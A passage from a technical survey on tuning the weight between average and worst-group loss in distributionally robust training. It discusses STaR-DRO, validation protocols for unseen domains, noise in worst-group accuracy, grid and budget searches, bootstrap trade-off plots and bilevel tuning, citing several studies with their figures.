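Ordinary DRO has the lowest worst perplexity by a wide margin, and its average is only 0.6 above that of equal weighting. But its worst excess over a single-language model is higher than that of every other method except training in proportion to the data. This is because it emphasizes languages that are hard for any model and neglects easier ones that could improve more. Subtracting each language's attainable loss before taking the maximum gives the lowest worst excess, but requires 39 additional models. The best method depends on how one defines the worst language, so a developer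 should choose a definition before tuning any weight.

Lookahead DRO has the best average on both measures, but its lead over equal weighting is 0.3 in perplexity, and the paper gives no intervals for it. Its worst perplexity is higher than that of equal weighting, which does nearly as well on average and needs no gradient products.

The first three rows of the table vary a different control, the exponent on data size. English has 55 times as much text as Yorùbá, and an exponent of 0.3 reduces the ratio of their weights to about 3.3. Most of the improvement comes from that change. Moving from there to equal weights left the average almost unchanged and raised the worst perplexity from 41.2 to 48.7. Training in proportion to the data gives such a poor average because the average weights every language equally, while the training objective weights every piece of text equally.

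### Limiting how far training moves towards hard groups

Group DRO's weights add up to 1, so any increase for a hard group takes weight away from an easy one. In 2026, Fodeh and colleagues reported that standard Group DRO harmed their three smaller Llama models, and they blamed this shift in weight for part of the harm. Their variant, STaR-DRO, limits the shift in several ways.

The task is to give each sentence of a message between patient and clinician one or more of nine codes, choose among 38 sub-codes, and quote the words that support the choice. The codes serve as the groups. The commonest has 930 annotations and the rarest has 26, about 1% of the total. Fine-tuning adds small trainable matrices to the attention layers and leaves the original parameters frozen. STaR-DRO then adjusts the loss as follows:

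1. Update the running average of each group's loss. A sentence that belongs to two groups counts half towards each.
2. Divide the running averages by their weighted mean over the groups in the batch. A value of 1.5 then means a loss 50% above the average for that batch.
3. Update the group weights with a rule that can set some of them to exactly zero.
4. Convert the weights into multipliers on the loss. Groups at or below a neutral level keep their normal loss, and harder groups get a larger multiplier, up to a cap.

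The update in step 3 concentrates the weights faster than the exponential rule of standard Group DRO. If three equally large groups start with equal weights and have relative losses of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, two updates of the exponential rule with a step size of 0.5 give weights of 0.19, 0.31 and 0.51. In a simple version of the STaR-DRO rule (a Tsallis index of 2), each update adds half of each group's relative loss to its weight, then subtracts the same amount from every weight and sets negative results to zero. The amount is chosen so that the final weights sum to 1. After two updates, the weights are 0, 0.25 and 0.75.

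If the weight multiplied the loss directly, a weight of zero would stop the model from training on the easy group. Step 4 prevents this by keeping training on that group at its normal strength.

The multipliers convert into a rough mixing weight by the same formula as for the repeated examples in Just Train Twice, w = (u − 1)p/(1 + (u − 1)p). Here p is now one group's share of the data, u is that group's multiplier, and the multipliers of all other groups stay at 1.

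Doubling the loss of the rarest code gives w ≈ 0.01, and reaching w = 0.2 would take a multiplier of about 26. For a code with a third of the data, doubling already gives w = 0.25. The same cap therefore produces a very gentle mixture for a rare group and a fairly strong one for a common group. Easy groups also lose some relative influence, even though their multiplier stays at 1.

STaR-DRO raised the F1 score for codes and sub-codes by an average of 1.1 points over ordinary fine-tuning across the four Llama models, and both scores rose at every model size. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, reached 81.5 for codes and 69.3 for sub-codes. The group results are validation losses, which fell in 70 of 72 combinations of model and code across Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. For the Llama models, the average group loss was 21% lower than with ordinary fine-tuning and 15% lower than with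 standard Group DRO. The large fall in loss and small gain in F1 suggest that much of the improvement came from changes in the models' confidence that did not alter the labels they chose.

One of the largest reductions was for the code marking patients' partnership-building remarks, the second most common code in the data, with 839 annotations. As with the survey questions, the difficult codes were not always the rare ones.

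Fodeh and colleagues compare training methods and do not vary a mixing weight, but their ablations include a change in regularisation strength. With stronger regularisation, the range of validation losses across the nine codes narrowed from about 0.22–0.34 to about 0.21–0.29. They describe the narrowing as roughly twofold, although these rounded figures imply a reduction of about a third. The highest loss fell by 0.05 and the lowest by 0.01, so in this case the worst group improved without the best one getting worse.

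## Which validation data and which score to judge the weight by

A sweep over w ends with several trained models, and the developer has to choose one using data that played no part in training. What those validation data contain can matter more than how fine the grid is. In the two-group example, training at weight w gives θ = 0.1 + 0.9w up to w = 4/9, and the mean loss on data with a minority share of s is lowest at θ = s. For s between 0.1 and 0.5, the best-scoring weight is therefore

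$$w = \frac{s - 0.1}{0.9}.$$

If the validation data have the same 10% minority share as the training set, the best weight is 0, which is plain ERM. With a share of 28% it is 0.2, and with groups of equal size it is 4/9, where the model reaches the worst-case solution. Each weight is right for a population like the validation data used to choose it.

| Validation data | What the score estimates | Weight that tends to score best | Cost |
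|---|---|---|---|
| ID validation set | Accuracy on new data from the fine-tuning distribution | Zero or small, unless the worst-case term also reduces overfitting | Almost nothing |
| Held-out training domains | Accuracy on a new domain that resembles the training domains | Above zero if the domains differ in ways that matter | One training run per domain for every weight |
| Group-labelled validation set | Accuracy in the worst known group | Large | Group labels, and enough examples of the rarest group |
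| Data from the target distribution | Accuracy where people will use the model | Depends on the target | Labelled data from deployment |

### Protocols for unseen domains

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that a method for unseen domains is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its settings. They compare three protocols:

1. **Training-domain validation.** Hold back part of every training domain, pool these parts and choose the setting with the best score on the pool. This is ID validation.
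2. **Leave-one-domain-out validation.** Train on all the domains but one, score the model on the one left out, and repeat until each domain has had its turn. Then retrain on all of them with the setting that had the best average.
3. **Test-domain validation.** Choose the setting with the best score on data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz treat this as an oracle, and they score only the final checkpoint of each run so that nobody can also use the test domain to decide when to stop.

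In their experiments, validating on a left-out domain led to worse models than training-domain validation did, even though it seems closer to testing on a new domain. One likely reason is that the models used for tuning are trained on fewer domains than the final model. It also takes more compute. With five domains and six weights, it requires 30 training runs plus a final one, compared with 6 for training-domain validation.

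A left-out domain also has to resemble the target. Chen and colleagues predicted California house prices, training on the eastern half of the data and testing on the westernmost fifth. They dropped the 30% in between to keep neighbouring houses from ending up on both sides, and chose each method's settings by cross-validation over geographic blocks within the east. Their mixture of average and highest loss had a mean absolute error of about $107,000 in the west, compared with $127,000 for ERM. Their method also replaced the raw data with a fitted distribution, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the weight. CVaR, also tuned in the east, had a mean error of $130,000, worse than ERM's, although its largest errors were slightly smaller. Eastern blocks can measure how well a setting transfers to another eastern block, but few of them resemble the coast.

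Test-domain validation overstates how well a method performs on an unseen domain. Part of the gain from choosing the weight this way is luck, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. The rest is real, but getting it requires data from the test domain, which isn't available in practice. Test-domain validation also favors the method over ERM. If the grid includes w = 0, the weight with the highest test score can never score below ERM, even if the worst-case term is useless.

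Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that the oracle protocol raised ERM's average over seven datasets by about 2 points. On Colored MNIST, where the colour of a digit is a misleading clue to its class, Group DRO beat ERM by less than 1 point with training-domain validation and by about 3 points with the oracle. These gaps are as large as many of the gains that papers report for new methods.

None of this applies to a developer who has a few hundred labelled images from the place where the model will run. It is sensible to choose w with those images, as long as the final score comes from other images from the same place. But the model is then tuned for that target, and its score is weak evidence of how well it would do on another.

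### When ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy

Most developers have only ID validation data. The usual justification for relying on it is that models with higher ID accuracy also tend to have higher OOD accuracy. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted the two accuracies on a transformed scale and found a strong, nearly linear relationship on variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, on satellite images from FMoW and on camera-trap images from iWildCam. The relationship held across architectures, training settings, amounts of data and lengths of training. It was weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals.

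In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) found the opposite relationship in several real datasets. They argue that earlier studies could have missed such cases because of the models those studies compared. Repeated ERM runs tend to rely on similar features, so they cover only a narrow range of possible models. When the comparison included models that relied on different features, some gained OOD accuracy at the expense of ID accuracy, and choosing by ID accuracy would discard those models.

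Two papers from 2025 offer explanations for the disagreement. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue that a strong positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy can be a sign that a benchmark doesn't test for misleading clues. If the shift were severe enough that relying on such a clue lowered OOD accuracy, higher ID accuracy should no longer reliably go with higher OOD accuracy. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found subsets of the OOD test sets, sometimes more than half of the whole set, on which models with higher ID accuracy did worse. The positive correlation over the whole set hid this. Because their method searches for such subsets, it shows that they exist but not how often a developer would encounter one.

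The correlation depends on what differs between the models. A larger network with better pre-training is usually more accurate everywhere, which produces a positive correlation. A sweep to choose w keeps the network and the data fixed and changes how much the model relies on clues that work on average but fail in some domains. We would expect a negative correlation there, as in the two-group example, where a higher w raises the average loss and lowers the minority group's loss. A positive correlation is still possible if the worst-case term also reduces overfitting.

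In Kim and colleagues' λ sweep for StarFT, ID accuracy was above FLYP's at λ = 0.1 and fell at larger values, while OOD accuracy rose. A developer using ID validation would have chosen 0.1 over zero, but OOD accuracy at 0.1 was 1.8 points lower than at λ = 1.

### The missing zero in dual risk minimisation

Li and colleagues cite the positive correlation as their reason for choosing DRM's λ, from 1 to 5, by ID validation. The scores from their sweep, which also includes λ = 0, make it possible to check whether the correlation holds for DRM itself:

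| Dataset | ID–OOD correlation, λ = 1 to 5 | ID–OOD correlation, λ = 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| ImageNet | 0.77 | −0.77 |

On ImageNet, adding a single point reverses the sign. Even without that point, 0.77 is weak evidence because the five ID accuracies are so close together. Still, among the positive weights, choosing by ID accuracy worked well. ID accuracy was highest at λ = 3 on both datasets, and choosing the weight on the OOD test data instead would have gained at most 0.2 points.

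ID accuracy on ImageNet was highest at λ = 0, where it was 82.6%, compared with 82.0% at λ = 3. These are reported ID scores, which could differ slightly from the validation scores used for tuning, but ID validation would probably have selected zero if the grid had included it. DRM's 3-point OOD gain on ImageNet therefore depended on leaving zero out of the grid, and ID data could not have justified that decision.

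DRM's ID score was higher than FLYP's on some of the other four datasets and lower on others. On FMoW, a developer looking only at ID accuracy would have seen a difference of 0.1 points and missed a gain of 4.6 points in the worst region.

Excluding zero can still be reasonable, because someone who expects the data to shift has a reason to accept a small loss of ID accuracy. But that reason has to come from outside the ID validation set, either from a prior judgement about how much accuracy to give up or from shifted validation data. FMoW includes a validation domain from different years, so it was possible to test λ = 0 on shifted images without using the test set.

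The choice of shifted data matters too. DRM was slightly behind FLYP on ObjectNet but far ahead on ImageNet-R, so a developer who validated on ObjectNet would have kept λ at zero, while one who used ImageNet-R would have been certain that λ should be positive.

### Worst-group accuracy and its noise

To protect known groups, the obvious score is accuracy on the worst-performing group. Chen and colleagues used it to choose ε = 0.45 for LV-Group on the comment data, because nobody can tell from the training data alone how contaminated the deployment data will be.

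This score rests on few examples. If a model's true accuracy in a group is p and the validation set has n examples of that group, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 80% accuracy and 50 examples, that is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{50}} \approx 0.057,$$

or 5.7 points. A 95% interval runs from about 69% to 91%, which is wider than most of the differences that a sweep is meant to detect.

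Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, list the group sizes in several standard validation sets. They used half of each set for training and the other half for choosing settings, which makes the noise worse. The standard errors below assume 80% accuracy and an even split:

| Validation images or sentence pairs | Number | Standard error, full set | Standard error, half set |
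|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land | 133 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| CelebA, blond men | 182 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| MultiNLI, entailment with a negation word | 613 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| CheXpert, X-rays with no finding | 49 | 5.7 | 8.1 |

Ye and colleagues divide patients by race and gender into six categories, so the 49 X-rays include only about 8 per category on average. The test set has 54, or about 9 per category, so one image changes a group's accuracy by about 11 points. Their method's worst-group accuracy on CheXpert was 73.6%, compared with 72.7% for the next best method. The paper gives a spread of 1 to 2 points over three training seeds, but all three models are tested on the same few patients, so the spread leaves out most of the uncertainty.

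Comparing two weights on the same examples removes some noise, because both models get many of the same images right, but often not enough to show which weight is better. Suppose two models disagree on 8 of the 50 examples, and the first is right on 6 of those and the second on 2. The first model's accuracy is 8 points higher, but a split at least that uneven would happen about 29% of the time if the models were equally good. If two models disagree on a tenth of a group, it takes about 440 examples from that group for a true difference of 3 points to be twice its standard error. If the group makes up 1% of the data, getting that many means labelling about 44,000 randomly chosen examples.

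Choosing the best of many settings tends to inflate its validation score. Suppose models trained with ten different weights all have a true accuracy of 80% in a group with 50 validation examples. If their errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 89% on average. Models from one sweep make many of the same mistakes, so the real figure should be lower. With a correlation of 0.75 between their scores, the excess falls from about 9 points to about 4. The lowest of several noisy group scores tends to be too low, which offsets some of this excess, but there is no reason for the two errors to cancel. A fair score for the selected model requires data that were not used to choose it.

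More validation data is available for the comment classifiers. According to Ye and colleagues, the standard CivilComments validation set has 2,944 toxic comments that mention an identity. That averages at least 368 for each of the eight identities, which gives a standard error of about 2.6 points at 50% accuracy. So if Chen and colleagues used that set, the 6-point gap between their objective and Group DRO is probably real, but the noise is too large to say that a weight of 0.45 is better than 0.40 or 0.50. Averaging over 20 training runs, as they did for the test results, reduces the noise from training but not the noise from the limited number of comments.

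### Tuning with few minority examples

When choosing settings, a noisy estimate of the loss we care about may be a worse guide than a steady estimate of a different loss. Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan (2026) tested this on simulated data in *Shaky Prepend*. Their algorithms start with one predictor for everyone and switch a group to a different predictor if it does better on that group by more than a set tolerance. The researchers arranged the groups so that one such switch lowers the total loss but can raise the loss in the smallest group. They chose settings such as the tolerance by either total or worst-group validation loss, and ran each experiment 20 times.

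With 26,000 training points, tuning by either worst-group loss or total loss improved the loss used for tuning. The exception was Sleeping Expert, a randomised method included for comparison, where tuning by worst-group loss raised the total loss a lot and helped the worst group only slightly.

With 260 training points, tuning by worst-group loss became unreliable. For Sleeping Expert, it could produce a higher worst-group loss than tuning by total loss. Zhang and colleagues advise tuning for the quantity that matters when there are enough validation data, and for total loss otherwise.

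That advice is harder to apply to w. Total loss on ID data tends to select w = 0, so a developer with few minority examples who follows the advice may end up with no worst-case term. The tolerance in these simulations also differs from w, which sets how much groups count, because it controls how readily an algorithm fits separate groups. When the minority sample is tiny, it may be better to fix w in advance from the range of group shares plausible in deployment, and to use the validation data only to check for serious problems.

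Delzer and Bender found the same difficulty with real image classifiers. They deliberately kept both training and validation data scarce, and they kept the misleading clue as strong in the validation set as in training. Very few validation images therefore contradicted the clue, and the researchers conclude that this made selecting models and tuning settings unreliable. They compared several correction methods and didn't sweep over w, but any sweep would have to use the same kind of validation set.

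They also object that earlier evaluations, including those by Sagawa and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, used validation data with plenty of minority examples. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images but 11% of the validation images. If the validation set had the training set's proportions, it would contain 14 of these images instead of 133, and the standard error of an 80% accuracy on them would be 10.7 percentage points instead of 3.5.

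The favourable split also changes the meaning of average accuracy. Birds on the "wrong" background make up 5% of the Waterbirds training set but half of its validation set. A plain average over the validation images is therefore not an ID score, and it should lead to a larger w than an average over images in the training proportions. If the validation set has group labels, it's worth counting the images in each group before trusting any validation score.

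### When the groups have no labels

Many methods for protecting unlabelled groups still use group labels to choose their settings. Ye and colleagues list Just Train Twice and four other methods as needing group labels for validation but not for training. For some of these methods, this can greatly reduce the number of labels needed, since a validation set is usually much smaller than a training set. But a developer who has no group labels can't expect to reproduce the published results.

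Developers who lack group labels can try to generate them automatically. Delzer and Bender tried a technique called SpRAy, which makes heat maps of the image regions behind each prediction and clusters them, so that a person can label a whole cluster at once. It struggled when the features were complex or the groups were very unequal, and developers need the labels most when the groups are very unequal.

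Another option is worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the class the model handles worst, which requires only the ordinary class labels. Ye and colleagues considered selecting by average, worst-class or worst-group accuracy, and used worst-class accuracy where there were no group labels. Each class is made up of groups, so the accuracy on a class is a weighted average of the accuracies on its groups. Worst-class accuracy therefore can't be lower than worst-group accuracy, and it can be far higher.

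The substitute works better when the group makes up a larger share of its class. The CelebA validation set has 2,874 blond women and 182 blond men. Suppose a larger w raises accuracy on the men from 45% to 85% and leaves it at 95% on the women. This 40-point gain raises accuracy for the whole blond class by only 2.4 points, from 92.0% to 94.4%, and a 3-point drop in accuracy on the women would cancel it. The same gain in the group would raise class accuracy by 20 points in Waterbirds, where half of the validation waterbirds are on land, but by only 0.9 points in MultiNLI, where the rarest group is 2.2% of its class.

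Worst-class accuracy may still work better than this arithmetic implies, if the settings that help a rare class as a whole also help its rarest group. Ye and colleagues provide a little evidence for this with BAM, a method that gives more weight to examples that a deliberately biased model gets wrong. They chose its settings in two ways, once using group labels and once by finding the smallest difference in accuracy between classes. Worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI was 71.2% with the labels and 70.8% without them, well within the spread between runs. On CivilComments it was 79.3% for both.

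Ye and colleagues' own method, which uses no group labels at any stage, reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.2% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, compared with 72.6% and 47.2% for ERM. They don't report its results when the settings are chosen by average or worst-group accuracy, so we don't know how much accuracy it loses by using the substitute.

A developer who pays for group labels on held-out data can also train on them. Deep feature reweighting retrains only the last layer, on a group-balanced part of the validation set. In the same comparison, its worst-group accuracy was 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, while Just Train Twice, which uses the labels only to choose settings, reached 86.7% and 81.1%. On MultiNLI, Just Train Twice did better, with 72.6% against 70.8%.

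Held-out data can be valuable for training even without group labels, but training on it leaves less for choosing the weight. When Ye and colleagues trained on 50% of the Waterbirds validation set instead of 10%, worst-group accuracy rose from 83.0% to 92.2%.

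## Ways to search for the weight

After choosing the validation data and the score, the developer still has to decide which weights to try, how many times to repeat each run, and what to do when two weights score almost the same. These choices greatly affect how much compute the search takes, because each new value of w normally means fine-tuning the model again.

### A grid with repeated seeds

A grid search trains a model at each of several weights and keeps the one with the best score. The obvious grid takes even steps in w, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. Even steps in λ cover a very different range. The five λ values from 1 to 5 that Li and colleagues used for dual risk minimisation (DRM) correspond to w from 0.50 to 0.83. In the two-group example, all five would give the same model, because the solution stays the same once w reaches 4/9.

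Multiplying λ by a roughly constant factor works better. This spaces the weights evenly in log(w/(1 − w)), so they lie closer together near 0 and 1. A factor of about three gives the grid below, shown with the exact losses from the two-group example. The developer has to add the end points, 0 and 1, by hand because multiplying never reaches them.

| λ | w | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|
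| 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.810 |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.091 | 0.764 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.097 | 0.669 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.133 | 0.479 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| no average term | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The average loss nearly doubles between w = 0.23 and w = 0.50, so a second round of the search could add λ = 0.5 (w = 0.33), where the average loss is 0.18 and the worst-case loss is 0.36.

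Real curves are less smooth, because two runs at the same weight give different models. If worst-group accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds, the difference between two weights' means has a standard error of 2 × √(2/3) ≈ 1.6 points with three seeds per weight, and 0.9 points with nine. Using the same seeds at every weight can reduce this error if an unlucky order of training examples lowers accuracy by a similar amount at every weight. More seeds don't reduce the noise from a small validation group. Neighbouring weights should usually give similar models, so a single high score between two low ones is probably luck.

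The main objection to a grid is the number of training runs. Shen, Lin and Wang (2026) point out in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* that it requires one for every candidate value. Seven weights with three seeds each take 21 runs, and tuning a second setting with four values at the same time would take 84. One way to save runs is to train every weight once and then add four more seeds for only the three most promising. That takes 19 runs, compared with 35 for five seeds of every weight, but an unlucky first run can eliminate a good weight.

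### A budget for the average loss

A grid search produces a curve of average and worst-case losses, and someone still has to choose a point on it. Choosing by worst-group loss alone tends to favour large weights, regardless of their effect on average loss. An alternative is to choose the model with the lowest worst-case loss among those whose average loss stays within a stated margin. This reverses the Hodges–Lehmann rule, which minimises average loss subject to a limit on worst-case loss.

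In the two-group example, the lowest possible average loss is 0.09. The average loss is (θ − 0.1)² + 0.09, so if the developer will accept 0.10, θ can be at most 0.2. The worst-group loss, (1 − θ)², falls as θ rises towards 0.5, so the best choice is θ = 0.2. Since θ = 0.1 + 0.9w, the weight w is 1/9, and the worst-group loss is 0.64, down from 0.81. Accepting a further 0.001 of average loss would lower the worst-group loss by about 0.008, a rate the developer can compare with the margin.

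On the grid above, w = 0.09 would fall within the budget and w = 0.23 outside it. The developer can then try a weight between them and keep halving the interval. This search relies on the average loss never falling as w increases. The earlier proof guarantees this for exact minimisers on the training data, but validation scores can go up and down.

The size of the margin can decide the outcome. In the DRM sweep on ImageNet, ID accuracy was 82.6% at λ = 0 and between 81.5% and 82.0% at the positive values. With a margin of half a point, no positive λ qualifies. With a margin of one point, λ = 2, 3, 4 and 5 all do, and the best OOD score among them is 3.2 points above the score at λ = 0. (These are test scores, so they illustrate the rule but aren't a fair way to apply it.)

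Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO*, use a budget to select system prompts, the instructions a language model receives before the user's question, without any fine-tuning. They had 55 candidate prompts and wanted to protect people whose phrasing tends to get worse answers. For each of five language models, they scored answers to medical and consumer-finance questions on three measures across 24 styles of phrasing, which gives 72 combinations. Lower scores are better.

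The method assigns each prompt a share of use. It minimises the highest of the 72 expected scores while keeping the mean score no more than 0.5% above that of the single prompt with the best mean. Every quantity is linear in the shares, so a standard linear program solves the problem exactly. The researchers chose the 0.5% after comparing margins of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2% on the development questions, so it is a tuned setting and doesn't show how much quality anyone had decided to give up.

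The limit applied to the 20 development questions in each subject, and it didn't always hold on the 40 test questions. The mean was 1.6% above that of the best-average prompt for DeepSeek on finance, and 1.2% above for Qwen on medicine. In the other eight cases it stayed within 0.5%, and in four of those it was lower. The highest score fell in eight of the ten cases.

Xu and colleagues report that the mean and worst scores fell by about 13% compared with using none of the prompts. Compared with the prompt with the best average score, the highest score fell by an average of only 0.6% on medicine and 2.6% on finance, so much of the benefit came from using a good prompt at all.

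They also ran the method without a budget. Removing the budget can never raise the worst score on the development questions, but it did raise the worst score on the test questions in four of the ten cases. For Gemma on finance, the worst score was 2.16 without the budget and 2.04 with it. Limiting the average may sometimes stop a search from fitting the worst case too closely to a few development questions, although in the other six cases the worst score was lower without the budget.

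Mixing prompts makes the trade-off curve convex, because using prompt A for half the questions and prompt C for the other half gives exactly the average of their losses. Every budget therefore has a matching weight. When we apply a budget to a sweep of fine-tuned models, we can choose only among the models the sweep found, and these can't include a model like B in the earlier three-model example, because no weight produces one.

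### Drawing the trade-off by resampling

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, suggest plotting the mean of the out-of-sample loss against its variance and choosing a point by eye. They write about rewards to maximise, but the argument carries over to losses with the signs reversed. Their robust objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_Q \left\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] - \frac{1}{\delta} D(Q \,\|\, \hat P) \right\},$$

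where D measures how far the distribution Q is from the training data. At δ = 0 the objective is ERM, and a larger δ makes it cheaper for the worst case to move away from the data. So δ has no fixed conversion to w, although both start from the average.

The plot uses the bootstrap, a method that imitates collecting new data by resampling the old:

1. Draw n examples at random from the n training examples, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
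2. Train a model on this sample at every δ in the grid.
3. Calculate the mean and variance of each model's loss on the original n examples.
4. Repeat the first three steps k times.
5. For each δ, average the k means. Then average the k variances and add the variance of the k means, which accounts for the model itself changing with the sample.
6. Plot the resulting mean against the resulting variance, with one point for each δ.

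Gotoh and colleagues prove that these plots have a typical shape near δ = 0. Let g be the covariance between the loss and its gradient at the ERM solution, let H be the average matrix of second derivatives, and scale D as in the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For small δ and a large dataset,

$$\text{fall in variance} \approx 2\delta\, g^\top H^{-1} g, \qquad \text{rise in mean} \approx \tfrac12 \delta^2\, g^\top H^{-1} g .$$

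The mean therefore rises by δ/4 for each unit of variance removed, or 0.025 at δ = 0.1, for the same reason as with a small w. The mean also has a correction proportional to δ/n, which can be positive or negative, so a little robustness sometimes lowers the average loss on new data. This effect fades as the dataset grows.

They saw both outcomes in real data. In a logistic regression on 569 breast-cancer cases, δ = 0.2 gave the best mean log-likelihood, 1.1% better than ERM's, with 33% lower variance. At δ = 0.4, the mean was about the same as ERM's and the variance was almost 40% lower. In a portfolio problem with 10 assets and 50 months of returns, no positive δ improved the mean, so tuning by the mean would have selected plain ERM. But at δ = 3, the variance was 42% lower than ERM's and the expected utility only 0.07% lower. The researchers considered a δ between 2 and 5 reasonable. The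 usual alternative, an uncertainty set large enough to contain the true distribution with 90%, 95% or 99% confidence, gave solutions at the conservative end of the curve.

A developer can draw the same plot for w. In the two-group example, w = 0.05 raises the average loss by about 2% and lowers the variance of the loss by 21%. At w = 1/9, the budget solution, the average is 11% higher and the variance 44% lower. But variance also falls when easy examples get worse. Between w = 0 and w = 1/9, the majority's loss rises from 0.01 to 0.04, which narrows the gap between the groups without helping anyone. To protect a known group, it makes more sense to plot that group's loss on the second axis.

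The theorem covers smooth convex losses and small δ, so it applies to a linear classifier on a frozen encoder but not to full fine-tuning. The number of training runs also makes the method hard to use with a large network. The logistic regression used 25 resamples, and with that many for each weight, testing seven weights would take 175 runs.

Two changes to the algorithm seem sensible for classifiers with small groups. The first is to resample within each group, because otherwise the number of waterbirds on land in a resample of Waterbirds would vary by about 7 either side of 56. The second is to score the network in step 3 on the roughly 37% of training examples left out of the resample, because a network that has memorised the other 63% will seem better than it is if it's scored on them too. Neither change helps with a new camera or country, because resampling only reproduces the domains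 in the training set.

Researchers can use the same axes to compare whole methods. *Decision Making under the Exponential Family* (Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas, 2025) does this for an inventory problem. Its Bayesian version of DRO had a better trade-off between mean and variance than an earlier Bayesian method when each used only a few simulated samples.

### Learning the setting on validation data

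A grid search uses only the validation loss from each training run. If the developer could also calculate how that loss responds to a small change in the weight w, gradient descent could adjust w directly. In the two-group example, with a minority share of 28% in the validation data, the slope of the validation loss with respect to w is 2(θ − 0.28) × 0.9 for w below 4/9. At w = 0.1, where θ = 0.19, the slope is −0.162. A step of size 0.5 moves w to 0.181, and the next moves it to 0.196, close to the best value of 0.2. But a search starting at w = 0.6 would never move, because the model is the same for every weight above 4/9.

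Shen and colleagues apply this idea to Group DRO with a pair of nested problems, known as bilevel optimisation. Write v for the parameters of the last layer and φ for those of the encoder. The lower level trains the last layer on the training data:

$$v^*(\varphi,\eta) = \arg\min_v \max_q \left\{ \sum_{g=1}^m q_g L_g^{\text{train}}(v,\varphi) - \frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{g=1}^m \left(q_g - \tfrac1m\right)^2 + \frac{c}{2}\lVert v\rVert^2 \right\}.$$

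The upper level chooses the encoder and η by the worst-group loss on the validation data:

$$\min_{\varphi,\ \eta \ge 0} \; \max_g L_g^{\text{val}}\big(v^*(\varphi,\eta),\varphi\big) + \frac{c}{2}\lVert\varphi\rVert^2 .$$

Here q_g is the weight on group g, m is the number of groups, and c controls weight decay. The setting η limits how far the group weights can move from equality, and is unrelated to the step size η in the Group DRO algorithm. If two groups have losses of 0.2 and 1.0, their weights are 0.4 and 0.6 at η = 4, and 0.1 and 0.9 at η = 1. At η = 0.8 or below, all the weight goes to the second group.

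So η isn't equivalent to w. A very large η gives the groups equal weights, while w = 0 weights each group by its share of the data. The effect of η also depends on the gap between the losses. If the gap shrinks from 0.8 to 0.2, the weights at η = 1 move back to 0.4 and 0.6, whereas w adds the same share to the worst group regardless of the gap.

The algorithm adds a penalty that grows as the last layer gets further from its optimum, and updates all the variables together by gradient steps, instead of solving the lower level again after every change in η. Most algorithms for this kind of problem need a lower level that is convex in the model's parameters, which is why the lower level contains only the last layer.

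The tests use three datasets that Shen and colleagues altered so that the minority group also changes between training and testing. For example, the blond men in the CelebA training and validation images wear no glasses, and those in the test images all do. Their fuller version, Bi-HDRO, also learns a radius for perturbations within the groups. These are worst-group test accuracies in per cent, with the spread over three runs:

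| Method | Coloured digits | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 71.3 ± 1.3 | 59.2 ± 0.1 | 34.8 ± 6.0 |
| Bilevel, learned η, no radius | 73.9 ± 0.9 | 77.0 ± 4.3 | 57.9 ± 5.1 |
| Bilevel, η and radius from a grid | 73.7 ± 0.7 | 82.1 ± 2.5 | 57.9 ± 6.5 |
| Bi-HDRO, one learned radius | 74.0 ± 0.3 | 81.8 ± 3.5 | 59.5 ± 3.5 |
| Bi-HDRO, a learned radius for each group | 74.2 ± 0.3 | 82.8 ± 3.1 | 57.4 ± 2.0 |

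The bilevel methods do much better than Group DRO on CelebA and CivilComments, but learning the settings explains little of the gap. The method in the row that took its settings from a grid does about as well as those in the last two rows, with differences well within the spread. A second experiment, with group labels for only a small part of the data, isolates the effect of learning η more cleanly. Learning η instead of fixing it at 1 raised worst-group accuracy by 0.7 points on the digits, 3.4 on CelebA and 0.2 on CivilComments, but the CelebA results varied by 3 to 5 points between runs. The evidence supports learning η to save training runs, but not to find a better value.

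The gains more likely come from the upper level training the whole encoder on the validation data. In the digits experiment, those data include minority images rotated by 90 degrees, as in the test set, whereas the minority training images are upright. Training on the validation data gives the model information that ordinary Group DRO gets only through tuning. Average accuracy also fell on CivilComments, from 87.8% with Group DRO to 79.1% with the learned η.

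Training on the validation set risks overfitting it. Shen and colleagues bound the true worst-group loss in a simplified case without the encoder. The term in the bound that accounts for tuning grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of learned settings and n is the size of the smallest validation group. With 133 waterbirds on land, √(k/n) is 0.12 for two settings and 0.21 for six. If k includes millions of encoder parameters, the bound can't be of much use. Shen and colleagues extend the theory to include an encoder, but a developer should still treat the upper-level loss as a training loss and keep a separate group-labelled set to judge the result. Splitting the 133 images evenly leaves about 66 for each purpose.

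A developer could learn w the same way, with the mixed objective at the lower level, but the learned value would still depend on the validation score used at the upper level.

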